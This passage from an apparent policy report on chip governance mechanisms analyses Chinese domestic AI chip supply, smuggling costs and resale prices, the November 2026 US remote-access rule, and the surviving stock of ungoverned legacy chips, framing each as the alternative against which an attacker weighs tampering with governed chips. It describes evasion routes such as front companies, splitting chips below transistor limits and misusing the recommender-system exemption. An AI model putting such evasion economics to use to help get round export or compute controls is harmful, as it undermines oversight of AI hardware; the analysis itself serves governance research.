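In these figures, output barely grows between 2026 and 2028 because the HBM stockpile runs out while Chinese HBM production is still expanding. About 430,000 of the 2026 chips are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and by subtraction they supply nearly 40% of that year's H100-equivalents. The 2028 figure is a cautious baseline, since Huawei could also use smuggled HBM or put slower memory in more of its chips. In an extreme case that Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei spends more than $40 billion to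 smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply it, and output in 2028 reaches 11 million H100-equivalents.

The jump by 2030 depends on Chinese memory makers starting 2 million wafers a month and using 30% of them for HBM. Some forecasts of total Chinese capacity are nearer 1.4 million. Domestic supply could stay flat from 2026 to 2028 and then grow more than tenfold by 2030, so a designer who extrapolated from the first two years would miss the growth.

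### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that it made four times that many. Foreign parts probably explain much of the gap, because many of the processor dies in Huawei's 910C came from TSMC. Kessler's figure may have been closer for chips made wholly in China, but the origin of the dies doesn't matter to an attacker comparing prices.

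SemiAnalysis's 2025 projection of 805,000, which counted the stockpiled dies, came much closer to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both figures are estimates and Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for other parts of its model. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million agrees with what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

Forecasts based on wafer capacity alone have been much too high. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, but it also identified HBM as the bottleneck, and actual output has stayed far below that number. SemiAnalysis also expected Huawei's own factories to rival or surpass SMIC's capacity by 2026, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei still depends heavily on SMIC in that year.

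Forecasts of particular products have also been wrong. In April 2025, TrendForce reported market rumors of an Ascend 920 with a recent type of HBM, but the schedule Huawei published five months later skipped the 920 and listed the 950 next.

The more accurate forecasts tracked the scarcest input and included existing stockpiles. But stockpiles are hard to see from outside, and they can make an industry look more capable than it is until they run out.

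### Chips from foreign foundries

Some chips described as "domestic" were designed in China but manufactured elsewhere. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. SemiAnalysis puts the stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, nearly as many chips as Huawei will make in 2026.

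The US rule of November 2026, which also restricts remote access to chips, makes this harder to repeat. US regulations already required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, describes how smaller designers got round the presumption. Either the foundry verified the chip itself, or an approved packaging company confirmed that it had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. The concern was that Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia would split an AI chip into parts below the limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

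The new rule removes both options for designers based in China and other countries of concern, and for those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The location of a designer's ultimate parent company also counts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These designers now need approved or authorised status from the US government. An earlier rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change will give the government oversight of companies that seek advanced chip production in third countries.

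If the rule works, Huawei will depend more on SMIC's yields and capacity just as its stockpile runs out. Domestic chips would then be scarcer for a few years than the growth of Ascend output since 2024 suggests, so tampering with foreign chips would be worth more.

### Why the list price understates the cost

When a maker sells out at its list price, it must choose which customers to supply. An outsider cannot get an extra chip at that price and must outbid someone, wait, or use another route. Chinese chipmakers were rationing this way in 2026. Reuters' sources said Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller chipmakers, doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and supplied it with chips Iluvatar had reserved for its own use. Ma reports that SMIC adjusted how it allocated capacity because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than demand overall.

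List prices have been rising as well. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months before. The Straits Times put the increase at 60% and said Huawei still could not meet demand. Epoch AI had no authoritative price and assumed about $20,000.

Since a 950DT has about half the rated speed of an H100, the September quote is roughly $74,000 per H100-equivalent. A 950PR has the same processor dies and sold for just over 80,000 yuan, or about $24,000 per H100-equivalent. The 950DT's faster memory explains part of the difference, and its very short supply may explain the rest. An attacker whose work doesn't need fast memory has a much cheaper alternative in the 950PR, if it can get the chips.

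Rationing can raise the benchmark cost above the list price. Suppose a chip costs $9,260 to make, as in the example above, and has a list price of $20,000, but priority customers take the entire output. An outsider has to buy from one of them, and none will sell for less than $32,000, the value of the work the chip would do. The benchmark cost is then $32,000 per chip, and a designer who used the list price would underestimate it by more than a third.

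A government could order the maker to sell it a chip for $20,000, but a company would then go without a chip it values at $32,000. If the government cares about that company's work, as it would in a national AI programme, the extra chip still costs the country $32,000.

Once output exceeds what priority customers want, the outsider can buy at the list price, and the benchmark drops from $32,000 to $20,000 even if production costs haven't changed. Makers then have to compete for customers, which pushes the price towards production cost plus a margin, say $12,000. Most of the fall in this example comes from the end of the shortage and competition, which could lower the price much faster than improvements in manufacturing would. A new surge in demand could reverse the fall just as fast.

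Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. He thought the supply of AI memory might then roughly match demand, while computing chips could stay scarce. SMIC benefits when people expect a shortage, but the price rises and Huawei's own admission are also evidence of one.

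### Will domestic supply make tampering pointless?

One view is that Chinese chips will soon give attackers a practical alternative to governed ones. CXMT plans to expand its HBM capacity twentyfold in three years, SMIC has spare wafers for more Ascend chips, and Huawei is ahead of its own schedule. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, output in 2030 would be 14 to 20 times that of 2026. Ma quotes a Chinese analyst who calls the replacement of foreign chips unstoppable, whatever Washington does. Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated chip manufacturing makes hardware governance possible is getting shorter. Huawei is also considering markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, and exports would give attackers outside China the same alternative.

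Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, partly because developers such as DeepSeek achieve more with less computing power. Efficient software affects the benchmark only indirectly, by reducing the number of chips an attacker needs for a given task. Needing fewer chips lowers the benchmark but raises the tampering cost per chip. Efficient software does not make a chip cheaper to buy, and it can raise the value of what each chip produces.

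Cheaper domestic compute may also fail to reduce the reward for unlocking each new chip, because foreign chips are getting faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028 to have about 2.8 times the peak speed of the B300, a current model. If we ignore running costs, the price of a unit of domestic compute would have to fall by about 64% before unlocking the 2028 chip was worth less than unlocking a B300 is today.

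Bottlenecks could instead keep domestic chips expensive through the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Stacked Ascend chips arrive only in 2030, and their success depends on yields that nobody has shown for large AI dies. Demand will also grow. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market for computing power could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, so even a much larger output might leave few chips for outsiders.

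However, most of this evidence concerns the gap with Nvidia, but the benchmark depends on what a unit of compute costs the attacker. Even if Huawei made only 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, it could still have 10,000 chips to sell to an outsider, provided its priority customers had enough. The forecasts also stop around 2030, so the claim about the rest of the decade is an extrapolation.

For governed chips sold in 2027, the case that domestic supply will be expensive is strong for the first year or two of service, when unlocking would save the most. The case is much weaker for a new design. Given the earlier development times and service lives, a design begun in December 2026 would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and its last chips would leave service between mid-2035 and the end of 2041. Nearly all of that service would come after the shortage Zhao describes, and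 most of it after the last year in Epoch AI's estimates.

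## Smuggled and rented chips, and how enforcement changes their cost

While domestic chips are scarce, an attacker in China has to buy smuggled chips or rent from a data centre abroad to get ungoverned compute soon. Governments can abruptly change the price of both options by issuing or withdrawing a rule, or by breaking up a large smuggling ring.

### What a smuggled chip costs

A smuggler buys the chip, pays middlemen to move it, loses some chips to seizure and pays people enough to risk prosecution. The buyer then goes without the manufacturer's warranty and support. An original formula for the cost of one working chip is

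c = (P + h) / (1 − s) + j + w

P is the purchase price, h is the cost of middlemen, front companies and transport, and s is the share of chips lost on the way. Dividing by 1 − s spreads the cost of the lost chips over the chips that arrive. The charge for the risk of prosecution is j, and w is the expected cost of the repairs and support that the manufacturer would have provided. The values in the table are invented.

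| Part | Before | After tighter enforcement | Added cost per chip | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price (P) | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | Chip shortages, not enforcement |
| Middlemen and transport (h) | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,222 | Customer checks, site inspections |
| Share lost to seizure (s) | 10% | 25% | $6,000 | Searches, hidden trackers |
| Risk of prosecution (j) | $3,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | Indictments, location checks |
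| Missing warranty and support (w) | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | Manufacturers refusing parts or updates |

If all four parts rise together, the cost of the chip goes from $35,000 to $48,667, an increase of 39%. The increase is modest because the largest part, the purchase price, doesn't depend on enforcement. To double the cost through seizures alone, the authorities would have to intercept nearly 60% of the chips.

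They seem to intercept far fewer. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in chip shipments, but only in selected ones already under investigation, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. More often, investigators discover a scheme after the chips have arrived. Those chips keep working, so such an investigation raises j and cuts off later deliveries but has little effect on s. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so most of the legal risk falls on the people who get the chips out of other countries.

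The price a buyer pays can also be higher than the smuggler's cost. If a prosecution removes a large supplier, the remaining smugglers can charge whatever buyers will pay, just as holders of scarce domestic chips can.

### Resale prices

Epoch AI collected reports of individual deals. Dividing the resale value by the amount of compute gives the price that matters for the benchmark.

| Deal | Chips | Original price | Resale price | Mark-up | Resale price per H100-equivalent |
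|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker "Leslie Zhou" | About 2,000 | About $50 million | $103 million | 106% | $51,500 |
| Broker "Mike" | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | $47,900 |
| Broker "William" | 2,400 | Not reported | $120 million | Unknown | $50,000 |
| Sales reported by the Financial Times, April to July 2025 | About 24,000 | Not reported | $1 billion | Unknown | About $22,700 |

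The two known mark-ups differ widely, but the three brokers' resale prices are within 8% of one another. Buyers may have been paying a going rate, with each broker keeping what was left after costs. But three deals is a small sample, and the prices probably include the servers that house the chips.

Compute is much cheaper in the last row because the most popular smuggled chip by mid-2025 was Nvidia's B200, which is much faster than the H100 but not proportionately more expensive. The price is rough because Epoch AI estimated the number of chips in these sales. The servers in the largest alleged scheme originally cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the original, which would make the price somewhat higher than in the last row, at $27,000 to $35,000.

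Even the higher figure is well below the brokers' prices, so smuggled compute seems to have become cheaper while enforcement got stricter. This is because each new generation of chips offered more computing for the money. Smuggled compute, at about $23,000 to $35,000, was also competitive with Huawei's cheaper 950PR, which cost about $24,000.

Small buyers can get chips too. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, enough for about nine chips at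 $30,000 each.

The fall in price depends on new chips being ungoverned. Once new chips carry a working mechanism, anyone who buys a smuggled one still has to tamper with it. Smugglers could then supply ungoverned compute only from older generations, and faster chips would no longer lower the benchmark.

### How many chips get through

Every chip smuggled into China leaves a lawful supply chain and later reaches a user there, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one at each point. It used a Monte Carlo simulation for each, repeatedly drawing random values for every uncertain input to produce a range of totals.

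Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a note in the study puts the upper end at 60%.

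The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then increased the total to include buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that vendors handle about 82% of the trade.

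The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale estimate has a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Combining them gives a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI compute, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight, because averaging two skewed distributions pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, perhaps too much, since some deals appear in both estimates.

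Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in the diversion database. One is the Supermicro case, in which US prosecutors accuse some of the server maker's employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres seem to contain. If those chips were found in a lawful location, the known total would fall by 111,000 H100-equivalents.

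Two earlier estimates are lower. Researchers at CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used their figure to project the volume for 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets. The yearly figures don't quite add up to the totals because they are medians of skewed distributions.

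| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The intervals overlap, but this agreement is weak evidence because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

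In late 2023, CNAS judged that smuggling was still fairly small but correctly expected larger operations to follow. ChinaTalk's projection of 216,000 smuggled chips for 2025 was fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000. Their figures for total computing power differ more because Epoch AI assumed that about half of that year's chips were B200s or their successors, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Forecasting smuggled compute therefore requires predicting which chips will be smuggled as well as how many.

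By Epoch AI's median estimate, an attacker who needed 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 would have taken about 2% of that year's smuggled supply, and one who needed 100,000 would have taken about a fifth. The Supermicro scheme alone allegedly diverted about 141,000. A large attacker could therefore get enough chips from a single smuggling ring, but would lose its whole supply if investigators broke up the ring.

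### Lawful sales open and close

The price of smuggled chips also depends on what Chinese companies can buy lawfully. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier US controls. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, by April 2025, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for it. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips entered China over the next three months. The US lifted the restriction in July, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not establish whether smuggling rose again.

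The lawful chips cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than smuggled ones. This is partly because the H20 has fast memory, which the H100-equivalent does not measure, and buyers may also have paid for a warranty and a clean record. Cheap smuggled compute therefore does not fully replace lawful chips for every buyer.

The US government continued to relax its controls on sales to China. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chips sold there, which CSET cites as a sign of softer controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, went further in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The agency had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but it now reviews applications for the H200 and less advanced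 chips case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Beijing then held up the imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for approval to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received roughly 10,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile holds almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If Beijing released the stockpile, the benchmark for many Chinese attackers could fall sharply within weeks.

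### Prosecutions and location checks

The Supermicro case shows how long a scheme can run before enforcement stops it. Prosecutors say that $510 million in servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, and that the operation grew over time. The chips that arrived before the scheme was stopped stayed in China. According to Epoch AI, BIS blocked shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Anyone using public information to forecast the price of smuggled chips would therefore have learned late that this supplier was gone.

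Location checks could shorten the delay. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) concluded that they were feasible at a significant cost, and that they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also found serious shortcomings that policymakers had largely overlooked. It compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip. Only physical inspections and the signal-delay method described earlier met all its criteria, which included security and accuracy.

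The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. They still recommend inspections for following up leads. In an interview, Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, said that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter. A designer therefore has no reliable figure for how much location checks would raise the price of a smuggled chip.

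The cost of running the checks is easier to estimate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which expects a network of 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is well above the estimate Ansari cites for a much smaller network.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 supporters moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on exports to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even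 if the Act became law that month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. The committee text that Rehman quotes covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it apparently would not cover a chip already installed abroad while that chip stayed with its owner. Depending on how the Commerce Department applied the law, companies might also be able to comply through attestations, which would raise smugglers' costs less than signal-delay checks would.

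Nvidia has acted sooner. It will require overseas neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In South-East Asia, cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. These measures make it harder for a cloud company to buy chips and quietly pass them on, as Megaspeed's critics suspect it of doing.

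### The new limit on renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude compute that Chinese customers rented abroad.

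The new rule closes much of this route, but it did not take full effect at once. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security makes the rule effective on publication, 19 November 2026. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. Some shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day exemption.

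The threshold of roughly 750 H100-equivalents applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work and data and operate as a unit. An attacker could perhaps stay below it by renting from several unconnected companies. That might be enough for running a model, but a large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS calculates the total, and the details may change after the comment period ends in January.

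Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network, are exempt. A Chinese company could claim the exemption and train something else on the same chips, so the data centre would need a way to check the workload. Location checks wouldn't reveal the deception, because the chips would be where they should be.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries, so the rule makes smuggling harder too.

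Suppliers have set stricter limits than the law does. In early November Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). After the rule came out, sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The practical limit for a neocloud that depends on those sellers is therefore zero rather than 750.

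### Where the demand goes

Companies that can no longer rent still want the compute. Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 H100-equivalents and already holds enough governed chips to supply them. Renting costs $30,000 per unit, smugglers can supply 3,000 units at $35,000 each, and domestic chips cost $60,000 each. These prices are again invented, and all cover the same period of use, including running costs. Before the rule, the attacker rents everything and the benchmark is $30,000. Afterwards, it can rent only 700 units, so it buys 3,000 from smugglers and needs domestic chips for the other 1,300. The benchmark doubles to $60,000 although no other supplier has changed its price.

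If tampering costs $40,000 per chip at this scale, it would have cost $10,000 more per chip than the alternative before the rule. Now it saves $20,000 on each of the 1,300 units that would otherwise be domestic chips. Other former renters will also want smuggled chips. If they bid the price up to $45,000, unlocking governed chips becomes cheaper than buying smuggled ones as well, and the number worth unlocking rises to 4,300. The cost of developing the method is then spread over more than three times as many chips.

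Chip smuggling surged in the months after the United States restricted the H20, which fits the idea that buyers who lose one way of getting chips move to the next. But faster chips were also becoming available to smugglers at the time, so the restriction may not explain all of the surge.

Stricter enforcement against smugglers encourages tampering less among attackers who have no governed chips than among those who already have them. Suppose a smuggled ungoverned chip costs $35,000 and an equally fast governed one costs $33,000. An attacker with neither would pay at most $2,000 to unlock the governed chip. If enforcement adds $10,000 to both prices, that limit stays the same. But an attacker who already has a governed chip and can't sell it would now pay up to $10,000 more to unlock it. The chips most at risk of tampering after a crackdown are therefore those already in place, including those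 bought lawfully.

### Why a trend line fits badly

In May 2025 the United States said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips. In September it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by such companies, but six weeks later it suspended that change for a year (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2026 it gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment but kept most licence requirements for advanced chips (BIS, 2026).

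| Date | Change | Effect on the attacker's alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US requires licences for the H20 | More expensive |
| May 2025 | US abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Cheaper than expected |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, then China restricts imports | Cheaper, then more expensive |
| September 2025 | US extends restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted firms | More expensive |
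| November 2025 | US suspends the extension for a year | Cheaper |
| January 2026 | US considers H200 sales case by case | Cheaper |
| July 2026 | US eases controls for the United Arab Emirates | Slightly cheaper, if chips leak |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access and shipments to five more countries | More expensive |

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, despite "fits and starts". That fairly describes which products and activities the controls cover, but it is less useful for predicting the benchmark in a particular year. Someone who extended the trend from April 2025 would have missed the reopening of H200 sales nine months later, or from January 2026, the limit on renting. Beijing's decisions also don't follow the American trend.

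A designer can know the dates of some jumps in advance. The suspension for affiliates was due to end on 9 November 2026, and existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get their licences. Other jumps, such as the release of the H200s in Hong Kong, could come at any time, so a forecaster has to assign them a probability instead of a date.

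## Older chips without governance mechanisms

Governments have much less control over legacy chips than over smuggling and rentals. A mandate can require a mechanism in every new AI chip, but chips already in use will keep working without one until they break or their owners scrap them. Manufacturers stop making legacy chips once the mandate takes effect, though, so the stock can only shrink.

Older chips become more valuable when other ways of getting compute are cut off. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, relays a Financial Times report that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China had roughly tripled since late 2025, to as much as $82,000. If a server holds eight chips, as most do, the $82,000 price works out to about $32,500 per H100-equivalent, close to the top of the 2025 price range for smuggled compute. Some buyers had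 turned to gaming chips instead.

### Counting the surviving chips

A simple cohort model gives the legacy stock in year T:

S(T) = Σ n_k × s(T − k), summed over the years k before the mandate

Here n_k is the compute shipped in year k, and s is the share of chips still working at a given age. The table applies the model to Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, assuming that a tenth of the chips stop working each year. The yearly sums and the survival calculation are original to this report.

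| Year shipped | Million H100-equivalents shipped | Share working at end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 81% | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 11.2 | 100% | 11.2 |
| Total | 18.1 | | 17.2 |

The total is somewhat low, because the data cover only Nvidia and Google before 2024 and omit part of the last quarter of 2025. The 10% loss rate is an assumption. It is far above the replacement rates of less than 1% a year on the Delta cluster, but it also has to cover working chips that owners scrap.

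Shipments have grown so fast that about 93% of the surviving compute was less than two years old. If a mandate had taken effect at the end of 2025, most legacy chips would have had most of their working lives ahead of them.

### Stock and share

Suppose that every chip is a legacy chip on the day of the mandate, and that every chip sold afterwards is governed. After t years, 0.9^t of the legacy stock remains. If installed compute grows by a factor of g each year, the legacy share of it is (0.9 / g)^t. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The table also includes a 2025 estimate of 2.3 and a much slower rate of 1.5.

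| Years after mandate | Legacy chips still working | Share of all compute (g = 2.6) | Share (g = 2.3) | Share (g = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 39% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 4.1% | 6.0% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 7.8% |

Growth in total computing capacity accounts for nearly all of the fall in legacy chips' share. Even if none of them broke, their share would be only 0.8% after five years at the current growth rate. Epoch AI leaves depreciation out of its capacity estimates for the same reason.

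For a small attacker, the number of surviving chips matters more than their share. If the mandate had taken effect at the end of 2025, about 10 million H100-equivalents would still be working five years later, and an attacker who needed 1,000 would have to find 0.01% of them. Those chips might even become more useful over time, because a given AI capability takes less and less compute to achieve, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

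The share matters to an attacker who wants to train models that rival the best, because the compute required grows with the industry. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would reach about 10.6 million in June 2028, or about 80% of what would then remain of all the chips sold from 2022 to 2025. The pace may well slow, but an attacker relying on legacy chips would still need a growing fraction of a shrinking stock.

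### Failure, running cost and obsolescence

Legacy chips drop out of use in three ways, and an attacker feels each of them differently from a cloud company.

Physical failure affects both, and heavy use speeds it up. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before needing repair (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, and more of them were failing.

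Older chips become relatively more expensive to run as newer chips become more efficient. By Epoch AI's figures for rated power, an H100-equivalent of computing takes about 1,270 watts on A100s, 700 on an H100 and 475 on B200s. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips could therefore run about 79,000 H100-equivalents on A100s or 211,000 on B200s, so an owner short of power has a strong reason to replace A100s. An attacker who can't get B200s would pay about $700 a year more per H100-equivalent to power A100s than B200s, assuming electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the $23,000 or more that smuggled compute cost in 2025.

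Attackers can still get chips that a cloud company has retired and sold second-hand, and the sale may make them easier to obtain. A designer who used cloud companies' retirement dates to estimate when the legacy route ends would therefore set the date too early.

Old chips also become worse at running new models as those models grow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Holding it takes thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s but only six B200s. A standard server holds eight chips, so the H100s have to exchange data over slower links between servers. Older chips also lack hardware support for newer number formats. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 lacks, and the B200 added 4-bit.

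Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, listed in *Our latest work*, compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that rate continued, legacy chips would supply 0.7% of agent capacity three years after a mandate, compared with 4.1% of plain compute. One year of data is too little to establish a trend, and legacy chips can still run every model they ran when new.

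### Repair, salvage and stockpiles

Small companies in China repair chips that Nvidia cannot legally service there. By July 2025 around a dozen offered repairs, according to two of them. One said it fixed up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other could handle 200 a month and charged about 10% of the chip's original price.

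These two firms alone could repair 8,400 chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, so if a tenth of those failed each year, the two firms could repair nearly a fifth of them. At the larger firm's prices, a repair every two to five years costs $280 to $1,400 a year, which is cheap compared with buying another chip. The demand for repairs suggests that many owners disagree with Nvidia, which calls using restricted products without its support a "nonstarter", both technically and economically.

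In the cohort model, if workshops repaired half of the chips that would otherwise drop out, the yearly loss would fall from 10% to 5%, and 77% of the stock would remain after five years instead of 59%. The legacy share of all compute would rise only from 0.5% to 0.65%. Repair therefore helps small attackers far more than those who need frontier scale.

Spare parts limit how long older chips can be kept running. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found Chinese repair shops salvaging silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned chips, so a broken chip can supply parts to repair others. High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace. Chinese chipmakers are using up the stockpile, so repairers would probably have to outbid them for memory or salvage it from dead boards.

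Whole chips can also sit in storage, like the H200s in Hong Kong. A stored chip hardly wears out, although it still falls behind newer models. If 600,000 chips went into service on the day of a mandate, about 354,000 would still work five years later, compared with 486,000 if they spent the first three of those years in storage.

### What a year's delay costs

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that delaying governance mechanisms could make them much less useful. Manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, and those chips are harder to govern.

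The cohort model gives a rough idea of the effect. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table assumes that this growth continues to 2027 and, as before, that a tenth of the chips are lost each year.

| Mandate takes effect at the end of | Legacy stock that day (million H100-equivalents) | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 17 | 10 |
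| 2026 | 44 | 26 |
| 2027 | 109 | 64 |

Each year of delay makes the stock of older chips about two and a half times as large, and at losses of 10% a year, it would take almost nine years to shrink back. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Slower growth would make delay less harmful. Even the date in the last row is early for a new hardware design, because a design begun in December 2026 would go on sale in mid-2028 at best.

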